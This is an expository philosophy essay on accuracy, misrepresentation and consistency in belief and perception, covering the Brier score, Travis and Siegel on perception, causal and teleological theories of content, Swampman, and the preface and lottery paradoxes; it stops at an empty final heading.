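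A credence of 0.8 in rain is neither true nor false. (The belief that the chance of rain is 80 per cent is a different state, and may be either.) Its accuracy is a matter of how close it comes to the truth value of "it will rain", counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. The most common measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. It is the squared distance between the credence c and the truth value v:

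Brier score = (c − v)²

Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 in rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the distance may look arbitrary, but it has a point. Suppose that a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 in rain and is wondering what number x to announce. By her own lights, the score she should expect is

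0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2x² = (x − 0.8)² + 0.16

Her expected penalty is lowest when x is 0.8, so she does best to announce the credence she has. If the penalty were the plain distance, she would expect 0.8(1 − x) + 0.2x, or 0.8 − 0.6x. That is lowest when x is 1, so she would do best to announce that rain was certain. Philosophers have also used the Brier score to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability.

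Someone who hears a cry at night may be unable to tell whether it comes from a coyote or a baby. Some philosophers hold that the perceptual experience itself can be uncertain in cases like this, and conclude that it has no accuracy conditions, since no state of the world would make it simply accurate or inaccurate. This conclusion seems too quick, because a credence of 0.8 that it will rain isn't simply accurate or inaccurate either, yet it is more accurate if it rains than if it doesn't.

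### Getting it right by luck

A state can be accurate without being justified, and vice versa. Suppose the forecaster has good data behind her credence of 0.8 in rain, while her neighbour has a credence of 0.1 because his knee isn't aching. The day turns out dry. His score is 0.01 and hers is 0.64, so his credence was much more accurate, but hers was the reasonable one.

Reliability is a property of a method or source over many cases, so one lucky day doesn't make the neighbour's knee a reliable guide to the weather. If it rains on 80% of the days when the forecaster's credence is 0.8, her average score for those days is 0.16. If the neighbour stuck to 0.1 on the same days, he would average 0.65.

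Perception can be accurate by luck too. Siegel imagines a woman called Simone, to whom green things look yellow. While she is looking at a green cube, someone stimulates the visual part of her brain and accidentally makes the cube look green. Her experience is now accurate, but the cube looks green to her because of the stimulation, not because of its colour. Siegel doubts that Simone could know the cube's colour this way.

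### Can seeing be inaccurate?

The philosopher Charles Travis thinks it is a mistake to call experiences accurate or inaccurate. In his view, we see things and then judge how they are, and only the judgement can be right or wrong. Wilson, in *Are the senses silent?*, says that the details of Travis's case are obscure and that his opponents have often misunderstood them. But two lines of argument stand out.

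Travis argues that a thing's look can't give an experience a condition for being accurate, because the look doesn't determine how the thing would have to be in order to be as it looks. A lemon, a bar of soap made to resemble one and a small football disguised as one may all look the same. To be as it looks, each might have to be a lemon, or it might only have to be yellow and roughly lemon-shaped.

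The other line of argument comes from Frege, who remarked that we can see the sun but not the thought that it has set. *Siegel's Contents*, Travis's reply to Siegel, develops this remark. If Pia sees John walking, what she sees happens at a particular time and place. The thought that John is walking is general, since it would have been just as true if he had been wearing flip-flops instead of brogues. To represent John *as* walking, somebody has to bring the particular scene under this general thought. According to Travis, we do this by thinking, and seeing only provides the scene to think about.

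He allows that there are other kinds of accuracy but doesn't think they help. The mercury in a tube may accurately indicate that the temperature is 20 degrees. But if the size of piglet litters in the Spanish town of Zafra happened to vary reliably with the mercury's height, the mercury would indicate litter size just as well. So reliable co-occurrence doesn't settle what, if anything, the mercury represents as being the case.

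Something can mislead us without being inaccurate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a car in the driveway may mislead someone into thinking that her neighbour is at home, but nobody would call the car inaccurate. The usual reason for thinking that experiences can be inaccurate, which is that they mislead us, is therefore weaker than it looks.

Siegel answers the argument about lemons by distinguishing the look that a lemon has, which is there for anyone to see, from the way the lemon looks to a particular person. The first is part of the world and needn't settle what anybody's experience represents. The second is what matters, and she builds her own argument on it:

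1. Every visual experience presents certain properties, such as a colour, a shape and a place, as belonging to something.
2. Things are as the experience presents them only if something has those properties.
3. So the experience has a condition for being accurate, and having the experience conveys this condition to the person.

She gives several signs that the condition is conveyed to the person. Someone who sees a banana naturally comes to believe that it is yellow. Someone reaching for a doorknob shapes her grip to fit it before she touches it, even if she forms no belief about its shape.

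Travis rejects the first step. He accepts that seeing confronts us with a banana's being yellow, but he takes this to be contact with the yellow banana, not a claim that it is yellow. That seems a fair answer when we see things as they are. It works less well for the Müller-Lyer lines, which are equal, so there is no difference in length to be in contact with. Travis can say that the lines look just as equal lines with those ends do look, and that any error lies in judging them unequal. But someone who has measured the lines does not judge them unequal, and one still looks longer to her. Siegel's view straightforwardly explains what is wrong in her case.

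Travis has a stronger argument about hallucination. Siegel thinks that if someone hallucinates an airport while standing in one exactly like it, the hallucination is accurate. Travis compares this to a man in a bar who doodles a tall figure in a top hat with a tomcat under one arm, just as someone matching that description happens to walk past. The doodle isn't an accurate picture of the passer-by, however close the likeness, because it isn't a picture of him.

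Burge defends accuracy conditions on different grounds. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that they are justified by what they explain. Calling a plant's response to light "accurate" when it leans toward the sun would not help explain why it leans. According to the review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Burge holds that perception is different because some sensory states can be explained only as representing things correctly or incorrectly. For example, a nearby child and a distant adult may cast images of the same size on the retina, and vision scientists want to explain how the visual system still gets their heights right, and why it sometimes doesn't.

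This is a strong reason to think that something in perception has accuracy conditions, but that may not be quite what Travis denies. Another review, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Perception*, explains that he is asking for content the perceiver can recognise, so that she grasps what would make her experience accurate. Burge thinks this demands too much, since animals and small children perceive perfectly well without reflecting on what would make their perceptions accurate. Much of the dispute is about whether Burge is entitled to drop the demand.

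According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification*, Donald Davidson and John McDowell agree that experiences can justify beliefs only if the experiences have contents that can be true or false. Davidson concluded that experiences cause beliefs without justifying them. McDowell thought this left our beliefs disconnected from the world, so he concluded that experiences must have such contents.

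### Does a false belief break a rule?

Many philosophers think that having a false belief violates a norm, much as an illegal move in chess violates a rule. They usually state the norm as "a belief that p is correct if and only if p".

Bernard Williams gave the idea its slogan, that beliefs aim at truth, in "Deciding to Believe" (1973). He used it to explain why people can't believe things at will. If a man knew he had simply decided to believe that it was raining, whether or not it was, he could hardly regard the result as his view of the weather.

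David Velleman held that belief differs from supposing and imagining in its aim. All three involve treating a proposition as true in some way, but only a believer does so with the aim of getting the truth right. The mathematician's supposition is not a mistake, on this account, because she did not have that aim. A believer need not be conscious of this aim, since Velleman allows that the parts of the mind that form and revise beliefs may regulate those beliefs for truth.

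Nishi Shah points out that when someone asks herself whether to believe that it is raining, she answers by finding out whether it is raining. If a friend offers her a hundred pounds to believe it, she may wish that she did, but the money won't help her make up her mind. Shah explains this by arguing that anyone who understands her question as one about *belief* already accepts that a belief is correct only if it is true. Ralph Wedgwood treats this norm as basic and uses it to explain others. On his view, for example, people ought to follow their evidence because they have no better way of arriving at correct beliefs.

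Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that any of this shows belief or content to be essentially normative. They argue, among other things, that if "correct" just means "true", the norm amounts only to the claim that true beliefs are true. Anandi Hattiangadi makes a similar point about meaning. A parcel over the weight limit fails to meet a standard, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to have done anything differently. Desires support this side of the argument, because their satisfaction conditions are not norms. A man who wants to humiliate his brother may get exactly what he wants, and nobody would call the desire good for that reason. Some philosophers, from Plato onwards, have said that desire aims at the good, but goodness is a separate standard from satisfaction.

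Glüer and Wikforss also argue that the norm can't guide anyone. A woman who tries to follow the rule "believe that it is raining only if it is" must first find out whether it is raining. Once she has a view about that, she already has the belief the rule was meant to govern. Wedgwood's account suggests that she follows the norm indirectly, by following her evidence. This seems right, but a critic can reply that only the rule about evidence is then guiding her.

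A norm of truth, if there is one, probably comes from the attitude rather than the content. The same content can occur in a belief, a desire and a supposition, but if it is false, only the believer seems to have done anything wrong.

It is also hard to say what the norm requires. The obvious version is that a person ought to believe that p if and only if p is true. Nobody could meet this standard, since there are more truths about the grains of sand on one beach than anyone could believe. Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi raised a deeper problem in 2007, which doesn't depend on the limits of memory. Consider the proposition that it is raining and nobody believes that it is. This could easily be true, say in the middle of the night, and then according to the norm Anna ought to believe it. But if she did, she would believe that it was raining, which would make the proposition false, so she can't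 follow the norm and end up with a true belief.

Saying that she *may* believe whatever is true doesn't help much, because she would lose permission to believe the troublesome proposition as soon as she believed it. The claim about correctness fares better, provided that it applies only to beliefs people actually have. Any belief in that proposition would be false and therefore incorrect, which isn't paradoxical.

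A rule against believing what is false also survives, since Anna can obey it by not forming the belief. But avoiding error and finding the truth are different aims, as William James pointed out in 1896, and someone who believed nothing would never break the rule.

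## How a state can misrepresent

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, counts a state as misrepresenting only if its mismatch with the world is a failure within the system's own organisation. By this criterion, a tree with too few rings for its age does not misrepresent its age, because the mismatch is a failure only for the person who counts the rings.

The British philosopher Paul Grice called the sense in which smoke means fire "natural meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Colleen, whose spots mean that she has measles. If an allergy turns out to have caused the spots, they never meant measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has the disease, so it can be false, and so can a thought.

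Many researchers use a weaker notion, natural information, on which one thing carries information about another if it makes the other more probable. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine carries information about fire in this sense, because smoke usually comes with fire, but the smoke isn't false. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She may reach left for a cup on her right, and we would naturally say that her visual system has misrepresented where the cup is. Yet her visual states carry as much information about the cup's position as anybody else's, because each position still produces its own state. Something besides information must therefore explain why she is wrong and other people are not.

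### Cows on dark nights

Causes still look like a good place to start. A photograph is of Judy and not her identical twin Trudy because Judy was in front of the camera. The simplest causal theory says, similarly, that an inner representation means whatever reliably causes it. Call the representation that people use to think about horses HORSE, in capitals to distinguish it from the animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some other things that might cause it, including zebras in the mist, Great Danes and cows on dark nights. The cows are enough to make trouble:

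1. A representation means whatever reliably causes it.
2. Horses reliably cause HORSE, and so do cows on dark nights.
3. So HORSE means *horse or cow on a dark night*.
4. So when a cow on a dark night makes someone think HORSE, the thought is true.

The same reasoning applies to the zebras and the Great Danes, so the thought can never be false. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory wrongly puts an "or" into the meaning of HORSE.

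Choosing the cause that correlates most strongly with the representation doesn't help. Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that his belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that he has been thinking about food than that there is milk. Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only causes operating in normal conditions count towards content. In good light, only horses cause HORSE. But Fodor asked why HORSE should keep its daylight meaning after dark. One could equally say that it means *horse* by day and *horse or cow* by night, in which case the HORSE thought that a cow causes at night is true.

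A theory also has to exclude causes that involve no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can make someone think of dogs without giving her a false belief. The theory also has to exclude the steps between an object and the thought it causes. A horse causes HORSE by way of light on the retina, but HORSE means the animal, not the light. Philosophers call this the distality problem. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call solving the disjunction and distality problems together "the hard problem" for theories that use only causes and probabilities.

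### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, from 1987, is that some causes depend on others. Cows on dark nights cause HORSE only because horses do, but horses don't cause HORSE only because cows do. On his theory, HORSE means *horse* if

- it is a law that horses cause HORSE,
- anything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, and not the other way round, and
- this dependence holds at any one time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

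We apply the test by imagining each link broken in turn. If horses no longer caused HORSE, cows wouldn't either, since they cause it only by being mistaken for horses. If the thinker had a better torch, cows would stop causing HORSE, but horses would still cause it. HORSE therefore means *horse*, and the thought about the cow is false. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, where a bell causes salivation only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean *food*.

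Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a surgeon with an electrode could make the relevant brain cells fire whether or not horses could. That cause doesn't depend on horses, so the second condition fails, as it presumably would for almost every representation in the brain. Things nobody can tell apart raise a different problem. Jewellers once thought jadeite and nephrite were a single mineral, jade. If jadeite had stopped causing their JADE thoughts, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa, so neither link was the basic one.

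The dependence also needs explaining. HORSE is presumably a pattern of firing, and it is not obvious why cows can produce that pattern only because horses can. The natural explanation is that people mistake cows for horses, but this assumes that HORSE already means *horse*. A defender can reply that the theory only requires the dependence to hold, for whatever reason. That may be enough for a correct theory of which states mean what, but it doesn't explain where meaning comes from, which is most of what the theory was meant to explain.

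### Dretske's learned functions

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, explained representation in terms of information and function. He said that a state *indicates* something if, given certain background conditions, the state never occurs without it. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, but it would stop doing so if squirrels began to press doorbells. A state *represents* something if it has the function of indicating it. Things can fail to perform their functions, so a state can represent something that it does not indicate on a particular occasion.

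Suppose a stable boy is training in daylight. Whenever HORSE occurs, he fetches a saddle, and his teacher praises him because there is a horse to put it on. Through this training, HORSE comes to cause saddle-fetching because it indicates horses, and it thereby acquires the function of indicating them. One dark night, after his training is over, a cow by the gate causes HORSE and he fetches the saddle. HORSE still has the function of indicating horses but fails to perform it this time, so the boy's thought is false.

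Fodor replied that if a cow had wandered past in the dark just before the end of the training, it would have caused HORSE as well. So one could just as well say that the boy had learned a representation of horses or cows-on-dark-nights. Appealing to the fact that the teacher was teaching him about horses would explain the content of the boy's thought by the content of the teacher's. Dretske can answer that no such cow appeared, and that daylight was one of the background conditions under which HORSE acquired its function. But he then has to say which conditions count as background without choosing them to get the right result. It is also unclear when training stops, since people go on learning about animals all their lives.

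Dretske emphasised learning because of a problem he found in his first attempt. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This counts as a mistake only if the magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. In 1986 Dretske proposed that only a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing escapes this difficulty. The stable boy can learn to recognise horses by their shape, smell or neigh, so HORSE cannot have the function of indicating any fixed list of cues. Barry Loewer pointed out that the list becomes fixed when the boy dies. The proposal also seemed to rule out mistakes by inborn perceptual systems, and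 Dretske later stopped requiring learning for a state merely to have content.

### What evolution favoured

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that can't pump is defective. Teleosemantic theories explain content by functions of this kind. Most of their defenders accept that learning, as well as evolution, can create such functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they also regard the standard a function sets as purely descriptive. Saying that a heart should pump describes its history and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

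Ruth Millikan looks at a representation's consumer, meaning whatever uses it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. This response has helped beavers survive because there was sometimes danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. HORSE leads the stable boy to fetch a saddle, which has been useful only when there was a horse. So on Millikan's account, HORSE means *horse*, and his thought about the cow is false because the condition that makes his response useful is missing. Even if cows had fooled him throughout his training, HORSE would still mean *horse*, provided there were enough horses to keep the habit going.

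David Papineau starts with desires, whose content is the result that selection favoured them for producing. A belief's content is then whatever has to be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. If the boy wants to ride and HORSE sends him to the gate with a saddle, he will get his ride only if the animal is a horse. This account has difficulty with desires that nobody has had before, such as the desire to dance round a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns, because they have no history of producing anything. Papineau can reply that *carrot* and *dance* get their content from more ordinary beliefs and desires, and that people can then combine them. But he needs a principled way of saying which contents come directly from history and which come from combination.

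Karen Neander looks instead at how a system produces a representation. Part of the visual system may have evolved to enter a certain state in response to a certain shape. It responds to patterns of light only as a means of responding to the shape, which is how she solves the distality problem. Her theory applies to perception and not directly to thoughts. The boy's visual state would mean something like *horse-shaped thing*, and it would be wrong because the cow isn't horse-shaped. The concept HORSE would have to be built from simpler representations, and nobody has shown in detail how.

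### The frog

A frog will flick out its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving, including a pellet that an experimenter rolls past it. Philosophers have spent a surprising amount of time on whether the frog has made a mistake. The answer depends on what the frog's visual state means:

| Content | Fly | Edible beetle | Pellet | Its own leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fly* | True | False | False | False |
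| *Food* | True | True | False | False |
| *Small, dark, moving thing* | True | True | True | False |

Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog's state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things in a frog's pond had been flies, frogs that snapped at flies and frogs that snapped at small, dark, moving things would have eaten equally well. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. For example, a heart's thumping always accompanies its pumping, but only the pumping helped keep animals alive.

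This reply is right about hearts but doesn't settle the case of frogs. Responding to small, dark, moving things helped frogs catch insects, which fed them. Both steps helped the frog's visual system spread, so the system's history includes both the look of the prey and its food value. A theory has to say which of these determines what the frog's visual state represents.

Millikan says the frog's state means *food*, because snapping helped frogs only when there was food to catch. On her view, the frog misrepresents the pellet. Critics say that this makes the content too specific. Snapping also didn't help if the fly was diseased or a hungry crow was nearby, and it seems absurd to them that the frog's state should mean *healthy food with no crow about*. Neander says the state means *small, dark, moving thing*, because the frog's eye can't detect nutrients and evolution can't have favoured a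 sensitivity that frogs never had. On her view, the frog represents the pellet correctly, even though it isn't food. Frogs can still misrepresent things on this account, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch the experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs.

Paul Pietroski invented a case to show what is odd about Millikan's choice. Creatures called kimu can't see colours until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, and climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means *fewer snorf this way*. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that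 avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. But wanting to watch the sunrise is a good reason to climb a hill, and the same liking for red explains why a kimu would walk towards the flag.

Neander's answer therefore seems better for perception, where scientists want to know which features of a thing the eye responds to. But the frog's state may not have a single correct interpretation. Papineau thinks there may be no fact of the matter about what a state represents in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. That is acceptable for frogs but would not be for people, who can think *fly*, *food* and *small, dark, moving thing* separately.

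### Inferences and maps

Some philosophers, including Ned Block and Gilbert Harman, hold that a representation's content depends at least partly on its role in inference. The stable boy infers HORSE from "it has hooves and a mane", and infers "I can ride it" from HORSE. Horses fit this role and cows don't, so his thought about the cow is false. But he also infers HORSE from "there is a large dark shape by the gate", and the cow fits that description. If every inference he is disposed to make helps to fix the meaning, the disjunction problem returns.

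Another problem with counting every inference is that if the boy learned that horses can sleep standing up, he would make new inferences, so the content of all his thoughts about horses would change. A defender can say that only some inferences count, but it has been hard to find a set that everyone who thinks about horses shares and that is detailed enough to distinguish HORSE from DONKEY. Shea thinks the approach has had little success, except perhaps with logical words such as "and". Someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B", surely means *and*.

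A structural theory compares the relations among representations with relations in the world, as one might compare a map with the land. Two sets of items correspond in structure if there is a mapping f from the first to the second, a relation R among the items in the first set and a relation S among those in the second, such that for any x and y in the first set

x R y if and only if f(x) S f(y)

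On a map, R might be "is closer to the top of the sheet than" and S "is further north than". In the boy's head, HORSE might be closer to DONKEY than to COW in some measurable way, just as horses are more like donkeys than like cows. Paul Churchland gave this kind of account of how people represent faces. HORSE then means *horse* because it has the same place among the boy's representations as horses have among animals. The cow has a different place, so applying HORSE to it is a mistake. The boy's whole arrangement can also be more or less inaccurate, for example if it puts DONKEY closer to COW than to HORSE.

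Correspondences are very easy to find. Suppose that A, B and C appear in that order on a sketch of a road and are meant to stand for the villages of Ashby, Barton and Corley, but Corley lies between the other two. The sketch is wrong only on that mapping. If B stood for Corley and C for Barton, it would be accurate. Other mappings would make it an accurate record of three kings in order of their reigns, or of three saucepans in order of weight. If any mapping will do, the sketch represents nearly everything and can never be wrong.

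Defenders reply that only a correspondence that the system uses should count. A traveller who drives to Corley expecting to pass through Barton relies on one mapping and not the others. Particular cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fire when the rat is in particular places, and the rat uses them to find its way to food. The saucepans have nothing to do with where the rat goes. This answers the objection, but structure alone no longer determines what a state represents, so the theory now needs an account of use.

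### Success and failure at a task

Shea builds such an account around what content explains. People often explain success by accurate representation and failure by misrepresentation. If a man believes it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is, his mistake explains both why he missed his train and why he reached the platform nearly fifteen minutes late. A theory of content should show why such explanations work.

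He begins with what he calls task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that some process has stabilised. That process might be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. A state's content then comes from the correlation or structural correspondence that most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. The rat gets to the food from different starting points, and it has learned to do so because it gets to eat. It succeeds because its cells correspond to places. If the wrong cells fire, the rat misrepresents where it is, sets off in the wrong direction and fails to reach the food.

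Shea intends this account for the kind of unconscious states that brain scientists study, and sets beliefs and desires aside. But it might easily extend to the stable boy. HORSE correlates with horses, with cows on dark nights and with certain patterns on his retinas. The correlation with horses explains why he usually comes back with a saddled horse. He doesn't tonight because that correlation has failed.

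Unlike Millikan's theory, this one does not require a separate part of the brain that consumes each representation. That is an advantage because brain areas send signals forwards, backwards and sideways, so it is often impossible to say which one is the consumer. The theory also depends less on the distant past, which matters for the next case.

### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined particles colliding by pure chance and forming an exact copy of him. Philosophers call the copy Swampman because in the usual version lightning strikes a swamp. Davidson's friends can't tell the difference, but Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Suppose that on his first night he sees a cow, and the cells fire that would make Davidson think HORSE. If content depends on evolution or learning, Swampman has no beliefs at all, so he isn't thinking about horses and hasn't made a mistake. Most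 people find this very hard to accept.

Dretske replied that a thing can look as though it has a purpose without having one. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that produces a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. Nobody built the gauge to do anything, so it hasn't failed to do anything, even though we might call it broken. Millikan and Neander say that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant because they want to know what representation actually is. Swampman's states might only seem to be beliefs, just as the liquid on Twin Earth would only seem to be water.

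The comparison with water is weak because water's chemical structure explains why it boils and freezes when it does, whereas it isn't obvious that a believer's past explains what he does. Swampman would behave exactly as Davidson would, despite their different pasts. Conscious experience is a further problem. If Swampman's brain gives him the same experiences as Davidson's, a ripe tomato will look red to him, and that experience seems to have content. Dretske accepted the consequence that Swampman is not conscious either.

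Shea thinks that when Swampman first appears, there is nothing for content to explain, because no outcome yet counts as success or failure for him. That changes once he begins to eat, avoid obstacles and learn from the results, so he needs a history of his own for his states to have content, but not an evolutionary one. This view is much easier to believe than one on which he could live for forty years without having a thought. But it still has the awkward result that he can't be wrong about the first cow he sees, though he may well be wrong about another soon afterwards.

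### Content from conscious experience

Swampman is no problem for those who think that content comes from consciousness. On this view, known as phenomenal intentionality, what it is like to have a thought determines its content. Philosophers such as Terence Horgan, John Tienson and David Pitt hold that what it is like to think that there is a horse by the gate differs from what it is like to think that there is a cow there. The stable boy has the first experience, so his thought is about a horse, whatever caused it, and it is false. If Swampman has the same experience, his thought is false too.

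The frog case is part of the motivation for this view. Supporters argue that causes and functions will always leave several candidates for what a state means, whereas people's thoughts have definite meanings. They need to settle what the frog's state means only if frogs are conscious, and then the answer depends on what snapping at a fly is like for a frog.

The view has trouble with thoughts about particular things. Someone thinking of Judy might have exactly the same experience as someone thinking of her twin, Trudy, but if Judy is in Rome and Trudy isn't, the thought "she is in Rome" is true in only one case. Horgan and Tienson allow for this by saying that experience fixes only narrow content and that relations to the outside world fix the rest of the content. That seems sensible, but it then needs a theory of those relations, and the candidates are the ones already discussed.

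Unconscious states are a bigger difficulty. Someone walking down a busy street keeps track of other people's movements without attending to them, and if her brain gets someone's path wrong, she may bump into him. Something in her seems to have misrepresented where he was going, even though that state involved no experience. Such states might get their content from the conscious states they help to cause, although some may never cause any. Experience may turn out to be the source of content, but Shea prefers to first try to explain content in terms of something less mysterious.

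### What a state needs before it can be wrong

The theories agree that the stable boy is wrong about the cow, but they require different things for this to be possible.

| Theory | What must be in place | Could Swampman's first thought be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric dependence | A present pattern of causes, one of them basic | Yes |
| Dretske's learned functions | A history of learning | No |
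| Millikan and Papineau | A history in which using such states paid off | No |
| Neander | A history that favoured responding to a certain feature | No |
| Inferential role | A structure of inferences | Yes |
| Structural correspondence | A structure that mirrors the target, and a use for it | Yes, if the use needs no history |
| Shea | A use that selection, learning or survival has stabilised | No, but later ones could |
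| Phenomenal intentionality | A conscious experience | Yes, if he is conscious |

These requirements call for different kinds of evidence. A complete scan of the boy's brain could show how HORSE is connected to his other representations, and perhaps what would happen if one of those connections failed. It wouldn't show which of his habits had earned him praise, or what his ancestors' eyes had evolved to detect. Philosophers disagree about whether any scan could show what it is like for him to see the cow.

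## Consistency among beliefs and degrees of belief

The stable boy's belief that there is a horse by the gate is false whatever else he believes, but consistency is a property of a set of contents. A set is consistent if all of its contents could be true at once. David Lewis described once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the street and the railway were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three could not, so the inconsistency can't be located in any one belief or pair of beliefs.

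If every belief in a set is true, the set is consistent, because the beliefs can all be true together. But a consistent set can be entirely false. Someone might believe, for example, that Sydney is the capital of Australia, Toronto the capital of Canada and Istanbul the capital of Turkey. An inconsistent set must contain at least one false belief, but the inconsistency doesn't show which one, and most of the set can still be true. If a shopkeeper reads twenty receipts correctly but adds them up wrongly, her beliefs are inconsistent because those amounts can't have that total, yet twenty of the twenty-one are true.

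It is still a useful test, because people can often apply it without gathering any more evidence. Nobody needed a compass to see that Lewis was wrong about something. (Pierre, who doesn't know that his two names for London name one city, is an exception.)

Inconsistency is a fault in some attitudes but not in others. A guest who wants to stay at a party until midnight and also wants to be in bed by ten can't satisfy both desires, but she hasn't made a mistake. She would be making one if she intended to do both. A mathematician who supposes that the square root of 2 is rational wants to find an inconsistency, because that completes her proof that it is irrational.

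### The preface

Authors often thank their colleagues in a preface and then take the blame for the remaining errors. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) pointed out that an author who sincerely believes there are errors has inconsistent beliefs. She believes each claim in the book, or she wouldn't have made it. But readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes that at least one claim in this one is false. Both attitudes seem reasonable.

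Suppose that a historian's book makes 100 independent claims, and that each has a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The probability of at least one error is therefore about 0.63, and on average a book like this contains one. A probability of 0.63 may be high enough for suspecting an error but not for believing there is one. In a book with 459 claims, however, the probability of at least one error passes 0.99, so the historian has as much reason to believe her preface as to believe any single claim in the book.

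Whatever the facts are, at least one of her beliefs is false, because either the book contains an error or the preface is wrong. Unlike Lewis, she can see this, but she can't see which belief to drop.

### The lottery

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg had described a similar problem in 1961. Take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999. If that is high enough for someone to believe that ticket 1 will lose, she should also believe that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000. She then believes of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win.

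Many people resist the first step. They would say that a ticket will almost certainly lose, but not that it will lose, and they don't throw their tickets away before the draw. So perhaps nobody should believe something like this on purely statistical grounds. That reply doesn't help with the preface, which is the harder case because the historian checked each of her claims in the archives and has no such hesitation about any of them.

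### Which principle to give up

Both paradoxes rely on three principles:

- It is reasonable to believe anything that is probable enough.
- If it is reasonable to believe A and reasonable to believe B, it is reasonable to believe A and B together.
- It is never reasonable to believe a contradiction.

The historian can apply the rule about conjunctions repeatedly to combine all her claims into one long claim. Adding the preface to that claim produces an outright contradiction.

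Kyburg gave up the conjunction rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a way of scoring beliefs that supports him. A true belief earns R points, a false belief costs W points, and having no belief either way scores nothing. If someone's credence in a proposition is *p*, she should expect believing it to earn

*p*R − (1 − *p*)W

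This is positive when *p* is greater than W/(R + W). Suppose that R is 1 and W is 99, so that a belief is worth having when its probability is above 0.99. Someone who believes of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose is right 999 times and wrong once. She scores 999 − 99 = 900, whichever ticket wins. She would score 0 if she suspended judgement about all of them, so she is sure to do better with beliefs she knows to be inconsistent.

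With these values, however, someone who believes every member of an inconsistent set with fewer than 100 members would do better to believe none of them. If two propositions can't both be true, for example, someone who believes both will score 1 − 99 = −98 at best. This fits an observation by Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, that it sounds absurd to make one or two assertions and then add that one of them is false, but not to do so after several hundred.

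The drawback of Kyburg's solution is that ordinary arguments combine premises. If the historian believes that the king spent Monday in York, and that whoever wrote a certain letter spent Monday in London, she needs both premises together to conclude that the king didn't write it. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) calls the conjunction rule unreliable in cases like these but partly rehabilitates it as a "lossy" rule. The rule is safe to use in short arguments because the conjunction of a few very probable premises is still probable. If two premises each have a probability of 0.99, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.98, even if they are not independent. With ten such premises the minimum is 0.90, and with 100 it is zero.

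Others would give up full belief. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher of probability, thought that degrees of belief could replace it. The historian then has a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.37 in all of them together, and these credences are consistent. This removes the paradox, but it also removes the states that are true or false. The historian states outright in her book that certain things happened, and a reviewer who finds that one of them didn't will say that she was wrong, which nobody can say of a credence of 0.99.

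A third option is to treat consistency as an ideal that people may reasonably fall short of. In 1965 Makinson distinguished the claim that each of the historian's beliefs is rational from the claim that the whole set is, and he thought his example supported only the first claim. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that she must change her beliefs if she wants a rational set. Keith Lehrer advised giving up the belief stated in the preface, but in a long book that belief may be better supported than any of the others. By 2012 Makinson accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and was looking for criteria for when someone may keep them.

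Restricting the conjunction rule seems the best of these options. It lets the historian believe everything she has good evidence for, and it explains why she would be unreasonable to believe that her book is entirely true. She can still treat consistency as an ideal in the sense that an inconsistency is a reason to look for a mistake, if looking doesn't take too much effort.

### Too many beliefs to check

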